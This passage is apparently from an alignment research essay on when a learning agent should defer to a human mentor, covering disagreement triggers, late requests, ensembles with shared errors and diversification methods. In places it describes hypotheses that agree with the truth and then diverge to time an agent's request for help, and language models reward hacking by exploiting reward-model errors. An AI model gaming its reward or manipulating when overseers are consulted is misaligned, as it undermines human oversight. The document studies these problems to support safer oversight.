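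Harmful hypotheses can't push out the truth just by agreeing with it, because the odds between two hypotheses stay fixed as long as they make the same predictions. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, imagines a group of hypotheses that starts with more weight than the truth, matches its predictions exactly until the agent no longer consults the truth, and then diverges all at once. If α is low enough to include the truth at the start, the period of agreement won't remove it. If α is too high, the truth may be excluded from the beginning, and the agent won't ask when the group diverges.

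### Whether the agent can afford to pause

The limits on the number of requests don't restrict when the last one will come. Demski points out that if the hypotheses are arbitrary programs up to some length, the time needed to find the true one can grow faster than any computable function of that length, because a short program can run for an extraordinarily long time before its output changes. Developers therefore cannot keep the agent in a safe training environment until it has made its last request, and a mentor has to be available indefinitely.

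An agent can ask for feedback at a bad time. Demski's example is a self-driving car that asks in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre. A harmful hypothesis can't control the car's action as long as a sound one disagrees, but it can control when they disagree, and so when the car asks. Demski considers this the most serious objection to consensus methods. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking never makes a safe agent unsafe, though she says people should question this assumption.

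How much harm a well-timed request can do depends on the task. Each hypothesis can force only one request before the mentor's answer eliminates it. Choosing one step out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information, which is very little compared with the influence a system has if it controls its own outputs. A designer can also alert the mentor a few steps before a likely disagreement, which would give a driver, for example, time to look at the road. That works for a car whose next few seconds are fairly predictable. It doesn't work if the disagreement depends on something that happens without warning, and it is unnecessary in an office that deletes files once a day.

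Many agents may also pause together. Christiano asks whether deferring is safe, or whether all the aligned systems might block at the same time. Divergence by date makes this likely. Suppose 10,000 offices use copies of the filing agent, and each copy normally asks once in 1,000 days. A central team that can answer 2,000 requests a day usually gets about ten a day. If every copy has the same hypothesis about 1 March, the team gets 10,000 requests that morning and needs five days to answer them. Divergence by new input would normally spread the requests out, because different offices meet unusual cases on different days.

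A five-day pause is a nuisance for filing but could be a disaster for systems that run hospitals or power grids, even though each system would have been right to pause if it had been the only one. If all the copies are asking the same question, the team could send one answer to everyone, but then a single mistake would affect every office. Kosoy's reply to Christiano is to begin with a single AI project, which would work out how to organize the rest, instead of trillions of robots that all depend on human oversight. One project can wait for an answer without stopping anything else, but this doesn't help companies that already run many copies of the same agent.

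## When the first disagreement comes too late

The filing agent can safely wait until 1 March to ask the manager only if nobody will need the drafts it deletes before then. If the auditors request drafts from January, asking the manager on 1 March will be too late, because the manager can't restore them. Asking in January might have saved them.

The *last useful request* is the latest request for help whose answer could still prevent the harm. Let L be the step of that request and T the divergence time of the two hypotheses. If T ≤ L, their disagreement prompts the agent to ask while the mentor can still help. If L < T, the disagreement comes too late, and if the hypothesis that implies the harm is true, the harm occurs because the agent did not ask earlier. For a draft that the agent deletes on 10 January, L is 10 January and T is 1 March.

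T depends on the hypotheses and the inputs, while L depends on what people can still do. If the firm keeps backups of deleted files for 90 days, then on 1 March the manager can restore every draft from January and February, so waiting is harmless again. A robot arm can't retrieve an object it has pushed off a table, but a person can, so the agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) can usefully ask after it gets stuck. A designer therefore can't tell from an agent's predictions alone whether its requests will come in time.

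### A valve with a hidden limit

The following example is invented. A plant controller has to open one of two valves, A or B, every day. A is slightly cheaper to run, so the controller opens it whenever it predicts a normal pressure reading for the day. It has two hypotheses:

- Under h, A is harmless and the reading will always be normal.
- Under h′, the seal in A will fail on day 100 if the controller has opened A on more than 50 days. Until then, every reading will be normal.

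Suppose h′ is true. The mentor is an engineer who knows about the seal, and a new seal takes a year to make. The table shows the situation each morning, before the controller opens a valve.

| Day | Reading under h | Reading under h′ | Disagreement | Request | What the engineer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | no | no | save the seal by limiting A to 50 days |
| 50 | normal | normal | no | no | save the seal by switching to B today or tomorrow |
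| 51 | normal | normal | no | no | save the seal by switching to B today |
| 52 | normal | normal | no | no | plan for the failure |
| 99 | normal | normal | no | no | clear the area and prepare to shut down |
| 100 | normal | leak | yes | yes | limit the damage |

Opening A on day 51 decides the outcome, so L is 51. T is 100, which makes the request 49 days late. If a new seal took only ten days to arrive, L would be around day 90, still before the first request. If the engineer had a spare and could fit it in an hour, the request on the morning of day 100 would come in time.

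Even on day 51, a request helps only if the engineer mentions the seal or takes over the choice of valve. If the engineer only supplies the day's reading, a request can't save the seal on any day.

The seal could still survive by luck. Suppose that under a third hypothesis, A jams in frost, and there is a frost on day 20. The controller then asks for help, and the engineer may mention the seal while discussing the valve. But h′ didn't prompt that request, and in a mild winter the controller wouldn't make it.

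### Why the run counts as flawless

By the KWIK standard, the controller's run is perfect. It makes 99 predictions, all accurate, and one request, which is the most that enumeration allows with two hypotheses. The standard scores each prediction separately and doesn't account for what the controller does because of it, or how that affects the plant later.

The guarantee holds for any inputs, so it covers the morning of day 100, when the controller correctly declines to predict the reading. It also covers situations that a better controller would have avoided.

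Some of the reinforcement-learning algorithms that inspired KWIK guarantee behaviour as well as prediction, but the behaviour guarantee has a similar gap. Li and colleagues give the example of Rmax, which limits the number of steps at which an agent's policy is much worse than the best one. Under h′, opening A every day is a poor policy on each of the first 51 days. From day 52, no policy can save the seal, so opening A, the cheaper valve, no longer counts as a mistake. A controller could satisfy such a bound and still lose the seal, because the bound only limits the number of bad days, and one can be enough to destroy the seal.

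### An ensemble above the lava

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested an ensemble on a problem with the same structure that lasts a few steps instead of 100 days. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin on the right, and removed every obstacle except lava. An agent that misjudges a jump lands in the lava a few steps later and can't correct its course in mid-air, so the last useful request for help comes just before the jump.

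The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points, each with a value function that estimates the total future reward from the current position. They combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates into a score, αμ + βσ, and imagined the agent calling a human whenever the score crossed a threshold. On 1,000 unfamiliar levels, they measured how well such scores predicted a fall into the lava.

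For agents trained on only ten levels, including σ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. One step before the lava, an agent that has jumped is already in the air, so the ensemble's disagreement was most informative when advice about the next move could no longer help. A human who could pause the game or lift the agent out might still have prevented the fall. The result is discouraging for early warnings because a value function is supposed to account for future consequences.

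The same paper describes an easier game on a grid of 25 squares, one of them lava. There, the catastrophe comes exactly one step after the dangerous move, and averaging the estimates of nine networks reduced the number of catastrophes. Combining the five CoinRun agents made no significant difference, which Kenton and colleagues suspect is because of the delay between the jump and the lava. On the grid, they also tried a classifier that blocks dangerous moves, but note that it would not stop a move that makes a catastrophe inevitable many steps later.

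### The coin and the right-hand wall

In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent playing CoinRun ignored a moved coin and went to the coin's old location, next to the wall at the right end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way still got the coin in 59% of the levels with moved coins, largely because the coin happened to be in its path. When the agent missed the coin, it kept going right, and in one level it jumped up and down at the far end with the coin behind it.

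Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask a mentor for help. They trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on levels with the coin at the far right. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They ran each test on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move. The first agent then continued by itself and did not learn from the answer.

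The agent's network gives each possible move a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then draws a move at random according to these probabilities. The researchers tried five rules for when to ask:

- the highest probability is low;
- the highest logit is low;
- the probability of the move it has drawn is low;
- the logit of that move is low;
- the entropy of the probabilities is high.

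The thresholds came from values recorded in training. For example, the agent might ask for help when its highest probability was lower than at 80% of steps in the training levels, which made it ask at about 20% of steps.

With each of the five rules, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the rules did not differ significantly. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. One interpretation Trinh and colleagues offer is that the policy became uncertain only when there was no coin at the wall and the level failed to end.

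These requests weren't always too late by the strict definition. If the terrain allows it and there is time left, the mentor can take the agent back to the coin, which may be why asking at the wall helped at all. But going back required a long detour, and the same requests would have been useless in a task where the agent couldn't go back.

The researchers next tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD. It learns to map the observations from training into as small a sphere as possible, and rates a new observation as more unusual the further it lands from the centre. Given the screen image as input, the detector barely improved on the five rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when given the features that the agent's network computes from the image.

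However, asking at random did significantly better than the five rules at the same rate of asking, and about as well as the detector. Trinh and colleagues think this is probably because random requests also come at the beginning and in the middle of a level, when the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin. The better version of the detector also asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin. The detector may therefore have worked for the same reason as random asking.

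The same would be true of the plant. A controller that asks on a random 5% of days makes about five requests in 100 days and has a 93% chance of making at least one by day 51. If the engineer explains the limit on A the first time it asks, asking at random is much better than waiting for a disagreement. If the engineer only chooses the valve for that day, like the mentor in CoinRun, the controller will still open A on about 95 days, and the seal will fail.

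To find out how good a trigger could be, the researchers trained two policies for asking directly on levels with moved coins. This isn't possible in most applications, where nobody knows in advance how conditions will change. Both policies did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone, but they learned to ask in different places:

| What the policy could see | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
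|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The first policy learned to defer when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The second tended to defer near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. From this, Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. In training, going right always led to the reward, so the network didn't need to track the coin. If the features omit the coin, an uncertainty measure based on them can't respond to it.

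This experiment tests the uncertainty of one policy, not disagreement among hypotheses. All five rules measure how evenly a single network divides its probability between moves, and a network that has learned only to go right can be confident as it jumps over the coin. An agent that kept both goals as hypotheses would probably ask in time. The goals imply different moves by the time the agent has just passed the coin, and it usually needs only to turn round to reach it. The experiment shows that measuring one policy's confidence is a poor substitute for keeping both hypotheses, and that a rule for asking can improve the average result even though it misses the moment when help is most useful. It doesn't show that a disagreement trigger would be late in CoinRun.

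### A wider comparison

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, presents a benchmark that tests similar triggers on many more tasks. It compares 23 methods on three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains on an easier or more familiar version of each task, without access to the expert, then has to decide when to hand control to the expert in a harder version. The score is the reward minus a penalty for each request, and the researchers combine the results for a range of penalties. The benchmark also appeared in a journal as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), short for "yield and request control".

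The triggers included five measures of one policy's confidence, such as its entropy and the gap between its two highest probabilities. Others were Deep SVDD with various inputs and random asking at a rate the researchers tuned in advance. None used an ensemble, so the benchmark doesn't test disagreement either.

Even the most successful triggers came first in only three of the 19 tasks, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. The confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten tasks, but Deep SVDD did better in the experiment with the moved coin. These results are compatible because the benchmark's version of CoinRun changes from easy levels to hard ones and doesn't move the coin. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple confidence measures often suffice when the change mainly affects how the agent behaves and not what its surroundings look like.

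They also trained policies on the test tasks themselves, with access to the expert, to decide when to ask for help. In 15 of the 19 tasks, policies that could see the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or outputs. This supports the explanation for the agent's behaviour in CoinRun, since a network that learns only to act alone may not develop features that show when it needs help. The ordinary triggers often scored far lower than the policies trained on the test tasks. When the robot arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the worst of these policies scored 0.83 and the best ordinary trigger scored 0.73.

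Ordinary triggers came close to the best possible score in only a few tasks, including a maze with a gap in a strip of lava. The agent was confident on safe ground and uncertain at the edge. As in Kenton and colleagues' grid, the danger is one step away, so the agent can wait until it is uncertain and still ask in time. But the benchmark doesn't separately measure whether a request came before the last useful moment, and a trigger that fires late can still score well if the expert can repair most of the damage.

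### How long an answer stays useful

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less an answer helps language-model agents the later it arrives. The study used 84 tasks whose instructions left out something important, and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally takes. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed the gap. For comparison, the agents also did each task with full instructions, and with incomplete instructions that were never clarified.

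On a set of short tasks that involve using software tools, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was as follows:

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

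Information about the goal provided 95% of the possible improvement if it came after 10% of the run, but only 25% after 30%, and none after 70%. Information about the data lost its value more gradually. When it came at 90%, the agent did worse than with no answer, perhaps because it had to reconcile the information with work it had already done. Each row is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be noise. In a set of software repairs, information about missing constraints still helped at 90%, with a success rate of 0.68 compared with 0.56 for no answer. L therefore varies widely with what the agent doesn't know.

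Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, the value of an answer at t is at most

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

In the valve example, the value of an answer falls much faster. A controller that knew about the seal could still open A on the first 50 days, so only the action on day 51 depends on the missing information. After that day, C is 1/51 and the bound allows an answer to keep 98% of its original value, but an answer would have no value left. The paper allows for faster declines, but a designer who judged the urgency of a question by how much work was already affected would badly underestimate it here.

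In a separate test with 300 sessions of simulated office work, the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came after 43% of its actions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, after 50% of its actions on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. These tasks were longer than the ones in the table, so the comparison is rough, but the average first question came well after an answer about the goal had lost most of its value. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found a similar weakness. Agents passed 75–89% of its tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

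Hypotheses that agree until it is too late probably don't explain most of these failures. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, an agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters and the agent assumed calendar quarters. If it had kept both readings in mind, it would have found that they disagreed as soon as it had to choose a date range, and could have asked before building anything. That agent settled on one reading too early, whereas the controller in the valve case considers both hypotheses every day and still asks too late.

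In robotics, *RESCUE* (2026) compares when a monitor raises an alarm with the last moment at which the robot can still recover. That moment depends on the available interventions, how the robot carries them out and how much of the task's time limit remains. The paper also mentions PREFAIL, a system that identifies the latest point at which an intervention could prevent a failed lift.

Robot monitors can often warn earlier if more false alarms are acceptable. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) checks for unfamiliar observations and high entropy in the robot's planned actions. Requiring both signals for an alarm reduces false alarms, and the monitor still predicts 91% of failures. If either signal is enough, it detects more failures and detects them sooner, which the paper suggests may be preferable when a failure could endanger people. Lowering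 the plant controller's disagreement threshold can't produce an earlier warning, because its two predictions are identical until day 100.

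## When the members of an ensemble never disagree

The plant controller asks for help on day 100, too late to save the seal but in time for the engineer to limit the damage. It asks because it still has both hypotheses about valve A. Suppose the designer replaces the controller's hypotheses with five neural networks trained on plant records, and all five learn that A is harmless. On day 100 they all predict a normal reading, so the controller opens A without asking, and the seal fails with no engineer ready to limit the damage.

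A disagreement trigger fires at the divergence time of h and h′ only if the set it compares contains both. The enumeration algorithm considers every hypothesis in the class, but an ensemble compares only the rules its few members learned. If h′ fits the data but no member learned it, the ensemble makes no request at the divergence time.

The agent may never make the request later either. Query by committee draws new hypotheses at every step, so it eventually draws even one with a weight of 0.001, but the members of an ensemble normally stay the same after training. If they all compute h when the agent is deployed, they will all still compute h a year later, however many inputs arrive on which h and h′ differ.

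### How many members would be enough

Suppose that 99% of training runs learn h and 1% learn h′. In an ensemble of five independent runs, the probability that all five learn h, so that no member disagrees, is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. With 100 members it is still 0.37. The table shows how this probability depends on the share of runs that learn h′.

| Runs that learn h′ | Chance that 5 members all learn h | Chance that 100 members all learn h | Members needed for a 95% chance of including h′ |
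|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.90 | 2,995 |
| none | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

The last row is a realistic possibility, because training a network does not draw at random from all the rules that fit the data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that training favours simple functions in every member of an ensemble. They mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and then it does badly on patients who haven't been treated yet. If the drain is easier to detect than the collapsed lung, five networks may well all learn to look for the drain.

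The figures in the table also depend on the runs being independent. Designers usually start from a *pretrained* model, already trained on a large amount of general data, and *fine-tune* it on the task. Suppose that networks fine-tuned from one in 100 pretrained models always learn h′, and networks fine-tuned from the rest always learn h. A run that starts from a randomly chosen pretrained model still has a 1% chance of learning h′. But if all the members start from the same pretrained model, they always agree, whether there are five or 100.

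Even when an ensemble includes h′, the agent asks only if h′ gets enough votes to trigger a request. Suppose the agent asks when the minority has at least 5% of the votes. In an ensemble of five, a single dissenter has 20%, so the agent asks with a probability of about 5%, the chance of having any dissenter. An ensemble of 100 needs five dissenters, and the chance of that is 0.3% if the runs are independent. The larger ensemble is therefore less likely to ask about h′, even though it is more likely to contain it. To benefit from the larger size, the designer would have to let one vote in 100 trigger a request, but then the agent would also ask whenever a single network made a mistake.

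### Reward models with the same faults

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much the members of real ensembles have in common. They studied *reward models*, which score a language model's responses by how likely human raters are to prefer them. Developers train the language model to get high scores, which it can do by exploiting the reward model's errors. This is known as reward hacking. An ensemble should make it harder if its members make different errors.

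The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which sample of the pretraining text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble: a *pretrain ensemble*, whose members each come from a different pretrained copy, and a *finetune ensemble*, whose members all come from the same one.

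On data like the training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. In a task with summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing among a language model's outputs. When two reward models from different pretrained copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

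This variety helped when the largest reward models picked the best of several candidate summaries. An even larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary output of the same language model. It rated the pick better for 90% of posts with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model.

To see why the pretraining seed mattered more, Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models score the outputs that other reward models rated highest. The scores were clearly higher when both models had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy. Some errors from pretraining therefore survive fine-tuning, and every member of a finetune ensemble inherits them. The gap persisted in the larger models.

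But pretrain ensembles still had errors in common. The researchers trained language models against such an ensemble and against its members one at a time, then looked for odd changes in the outputs:

- An assistant trained to be helpful gave about half of its answers as lists, both with the whole ensemble and with three of its five members. In the human preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, and raters had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them.
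- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, but nowhere near that long.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding that the spread between an ensemble's members measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but is too small far from the training data. As training changes the language model's outputs, the outputs move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suggest that substitutes for ensembles that need less compute, such as randomly switching off parts of one network, may have the same weakness.

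None of these systems asked anyone for help, so the study doesn't test a deference trigger directly. It did test a similar way of responding to disagreement, a score that subtracts the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean. This score did slightly better than the plain mean for the smaller models on one task, but the difference was small overall. Reward hacking is also a harsh test, because training rewards the language model for finding outputs that every member overrates. A filing agent doesn't choose its inputs this way, so it might meet fewer of the errors that its members share.

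A model that judges an ensemble's outputs can also share its errors. The judge here was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When the researchers used a different judge, which hadn't seen those data, it found more reward hacking. Similarly, a mentor that is a trusted model rather than a person might approve of the agent's mistakes if both were trained on the same data.

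### Which errors more members can remove

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem that accounts for both halves of this result. Write the score that member i gives to some response as

r_i = r* + b + e_i,

where r* is the correct score, b is the average error of all the reward models that the training method could produce, and e_i is the member's own deviation from that average. In the mean score of n independent members, the individual deviations largely cancel, and their typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The shared error b stays the same.

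The theorem extends this from scores to behaviour. Suppose developers optimize a language model for the ensemble's mean score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As n grows, the model's true reward approaches that of a model optimized for r* + b, at a rate of 1/√n. If b is zero, this is the best achievable result under the penalty. Otherwise, a larger ensemble leads more reliably to the same biased result.

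For example, suppose the individual deviations for some response have a standard deviation of 1 and the shared error is 0.5. Going from five members to 100 reduces the typical deviation of the mean from 0.45 to 0.10, but the shared error is still 0.5.

The same equation shows why a disagreement trigger can't detect a shared error. The difference between two members' scores is r_i − r_j = e_i − e_j, because b cancels. The variance, like any other measure that depends only on these differences, is therefore the same whether b is 0, 0.5 or 50. When all members start from one pretrained model, b includes any errors they all inherit from it. Using a different pretrained model for each member makes these errors part of e_i, where the trigger can respond to them.

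People also often hope that a large ensemble will at least make disagreement a more reliable signal. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*) consider a classifier whose human reviewers can check only a small fraction of its decisions. They compare ranking the decisions for review by mutual information, which measures disagreement, with ranking them by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes that disagreement.

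In their mathematical model, each member's evidence for a label has three parts: a signal that points to the right answer, an ambiguity that affects all members equally, and the member's own noise. Some cases have more of this noise than others, so a wide scatter in the members' evidence suggests a noisy case. Adding members makes the noisy cases easier to recognize, but it also averages away more of the noise, so a case's noisiness becomes a weaker reason to think the ensemble is wrong about it. The remaining error comes mostly from the shared ambiguity, which the scatter doesn't measure.

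Let s² be the variance of the shared ambiguity, and τ₀² and τ₁² the variances of the individual noise in ordinary and noisy cases. With M members, knowing whether a case is noisy can change the estimated probability of an error by at most

0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²)/(Ms²).

For s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, this is 22 percentage points with three members and 1.3 points with 50.

Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members whose reviewers could check 10% of the decisions. In all 40 settings, ranking by disagreement alone sent reviewers a smaller share of the errors than ranking by entropy did, by 13 to 65 percentage points. A score that made better use of the scatter never beat entropy by more than 3.7 points. They note that real ensembles can have systematic shared errors that their simulation leaves out.

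Entropy helps when the members agree but are uncertain. Four models that all output 0.60 have no disagreement, but their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If they all output 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. An ensemble whose members have all confidently learned h will still have low entropy when h′ turns out to be correct, so replacing disagreement with entropy makes no difference in that case.

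To avoid building an ensemble, developers of language-model agents often sample several answers from one model and measure how well they agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes this as an established method for single questions. Its own tests on agents include a different signal, agents' stated confidence. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Overconfidence at late steps became visible only when the researchers analysed those steps separately.

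That result is discouraging for agents that report their own doubts, but it isn't evidence about agreement between samples. Still, there is reason to expect less from repeated samples than from an ensemble, because they all share the same weights and so have even more in common than networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model. They can reveal h′ only if the model they come from gives it some probability.

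### Training members to disagree

A designer can train the members to differ instead of hoping that one learns h′ by chance. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis. In their running example, a classifier learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, so the animal and the background predict the label equally well. The method needs these labelled photographs and a second, unlabelled set from the conditions in which the classifier will be used, where cows also stand on sand and camels on grass.

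DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, separate final layers that each make their own prediction. It trains the heads to predict the labels of the first set correctly and to make predictions on the second set that are, for any two heads, as close to statistically independent as possible. The heads can do both if one relies on the animal and another on the background.

Rewarding independent predictions works better here than rewarding different ones. Suppose the second set has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. A head that recognizes animals and a head that recognizes backgrounds agree on half of the photographs, and the mutual information between their predictions is zero. Two heads that both recognize animals have a mutual information of one bit. A head that recognizes animals and one that always gives the opposite answer also have a mutual information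 of one bit, because each prediction determines the other. A reward for different answers would favour this last pair, although both heads use the same feature.

The second stage is a form of asking for help. The system gets labels for a few of the unlabelled photographs on which the heads differ most, then keeps the head that predicts those labels best. One photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the heads.

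Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training set had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst:

| Method, with two heads or members | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choose a member with new labels | 36.0% |
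| DivDis | 82.4% |

In the second row, the system did request labels, but they hardly helped because neither member had learned to recognize the birds independently of the background. Requested labels can only select among the hypotheses the system already has. When DivDis supplied a suitable hypothesis, four labels were more useful than 128 were to two methods that fine-tuned an existing classifier.

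DivDis isn't always the better choice. On photographs of faces where the misleading feature predicted the label most but not all of the time, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. An older method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels that identified the groups.

*CoinRun* applies the same idea to the agent that learned to go right and ignored moved coins. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by moving right, and received no reward there. The ACE algorithm compared what the agent saw in these levels with its training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The system can then show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which is correct.

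With that single bit of feedback and some further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, up from 59.1%. A script that always moved right got it in 55.5%. A version that pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, without asking which was right, got it in 65.4%. So the agent gained about six points from having both hypotheses and another six from asking which was right. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it arrives at its candidates.

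### The need for later examples

Both methods need unlabelled examples on which the hypotheses disagree. If the second set in the animal example contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, all heads that fit the labels would agree on every photograph in it. Training could then make two heads more independent only by making at least one misclassify photographs like those it learned from. DivDis therefore needs inputs from after the divergence time, though it doesn't need their labels in advance.

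When hypotheses diverge on a new kind of input, a designer can often collect examples of that input early. Photographs of American tanks in sunshine exist before the classifier goes into service, even if nobody has labelled them. Designers can also let a game-playing agent explore levels with moved coins, since a mistake there does no harm. In the plant, however, collecting examples of what happens after A has been open on more than 50 days would mean destroying a seal.

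When hypotheses diverge by date, the examples seem easier to get, because the designer of the filing agent could take drafts from January and change the date to March. The manager could label a few of these invented cases in January. But two heads could differ about March drafts in countless ways. One might keep only the spreadsheets and another only the drafts with long names. These heads would satisfy the independence condition, though neither would resemble h′.

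DivDis even has an optional penalty that would work against h′. It discourages a head from giving nearly the same label to everything in the unlabelled set, because such a head is trivially independent of all the others. Under h′, the agent should keep every draft from March on, so a head that learned h′ would give all of those drafts the same label. A designer who knew enough to adjust the penalty for this would probably already know about the audit.

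Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, diversify an ensemble without a second set of data. Their method encourages the members to disagree about training examples that the ensemble currently gets wrong or has difficulty with. They tried it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and counted how many different answers an ensemble of five gave for each image. An ordinary ensemble gave an average of 1.05 different answers for familiar kinds of images, and only 1.23 for images of things outside the categories it was trained on.

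One version of the new method averaged 1.36 different answers per familiar image and 4.11 per image in that same unfamiliar set. An agent could easily use a gap that large to decide when to ask. Another version, the best at recognizing images with corruptions such as noise, gave five different answers for nearly every image, including familiar ones. An agent that asked whenever its members differed would ask about nearly everything. The researchers could still detect corrupted images with a graded score, which added up the highest probability that any member gave each category. The score averaged 3.98 for familiar images and 4.46 for badly corrupted ones.

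Ensemble members that disagree about hard training examples won't necessarily disagree later, when h and h′ diverge. Members can learn to differ about a photograph that could show either a cowboy hat or a comic book, because it is already hard in training. But the drafts that the filing agent sees in January are easy under both h and h′. Training on hard examples might produce members that differ about whether a file is a draft, while all of them still delete 30-day-old drafts on 1 March.

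### When the truth is outside the class

So far, h′ has been a hypothesis that the learner could in principle have had. If the truth isn't in the hypothesis class, even the enumeration algorithm's hypotheses can all agree and be wrong.

Suppose a learner considers only straight lines, and the true rule is y = x². It learns that an input of 0 gives 0 and an input of 1 gives 1. The only line through both points is y = x. When an input of 10 arrives, the learner predicts 10 without asking, because only one hypothesis remains and there is no disagreement to detect. The correct answer is 100. If the learner had also considered y = x², the two rules would have given different predictions at 10, and it would have asked.

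To an observer, this looks just like an ensemble with no member that learned x², but the remedies are different. More members or a different way of training them might find x² if it is in the class. If the class contains only lines, even a million members trained to disagree as much as possible will all predict 10, because no other line fits the data.

The enumeration algorithm detects that its class is inadequate when its list runs out, but this requires a label, and it won't request one while its hypotheses agree. Taylor and colleagues write that an ideal procedure would detect when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and would flag the predictions that might be wrong. The plant controller could do this on day 100, when a leak is visible whether or not the controller asks for help, but not on day 50, when every reading has been normal and there is no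 unexplained pattern to detect.

The alternative is to start with a richer class of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much the light level matters to the identity of a tank. After training on bright Soviet tanks and dark American ones, the classifier would still be uncertain about this variable, and therefore about how to classify an American tank in sunshine. They add that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice. The filing agent's designer would need to include a variable for something like an audit before anyone had mentioned one.

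### The cost of tolerating errors

A learner could also assume from the start that its hypothesis class is only approximately right. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) develops this "agnostic" version of KWIK learning, in which the learner assumes only that the best of its hypotheses has a limited error. The paper shows that an efficient agnostic learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

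A small example shows that even linear rules can need the exponential number of labels that Taylor and colleagues warn of. Suppose a linear rule multiplies each of d features by an unknown weight and adds up the results. If the rule is exactly true and there is no noise, the labels of d well-chosen inputs determine all the weights. Now suppose the true value can differ from the rule's prediction by up to 0.5 on any input.

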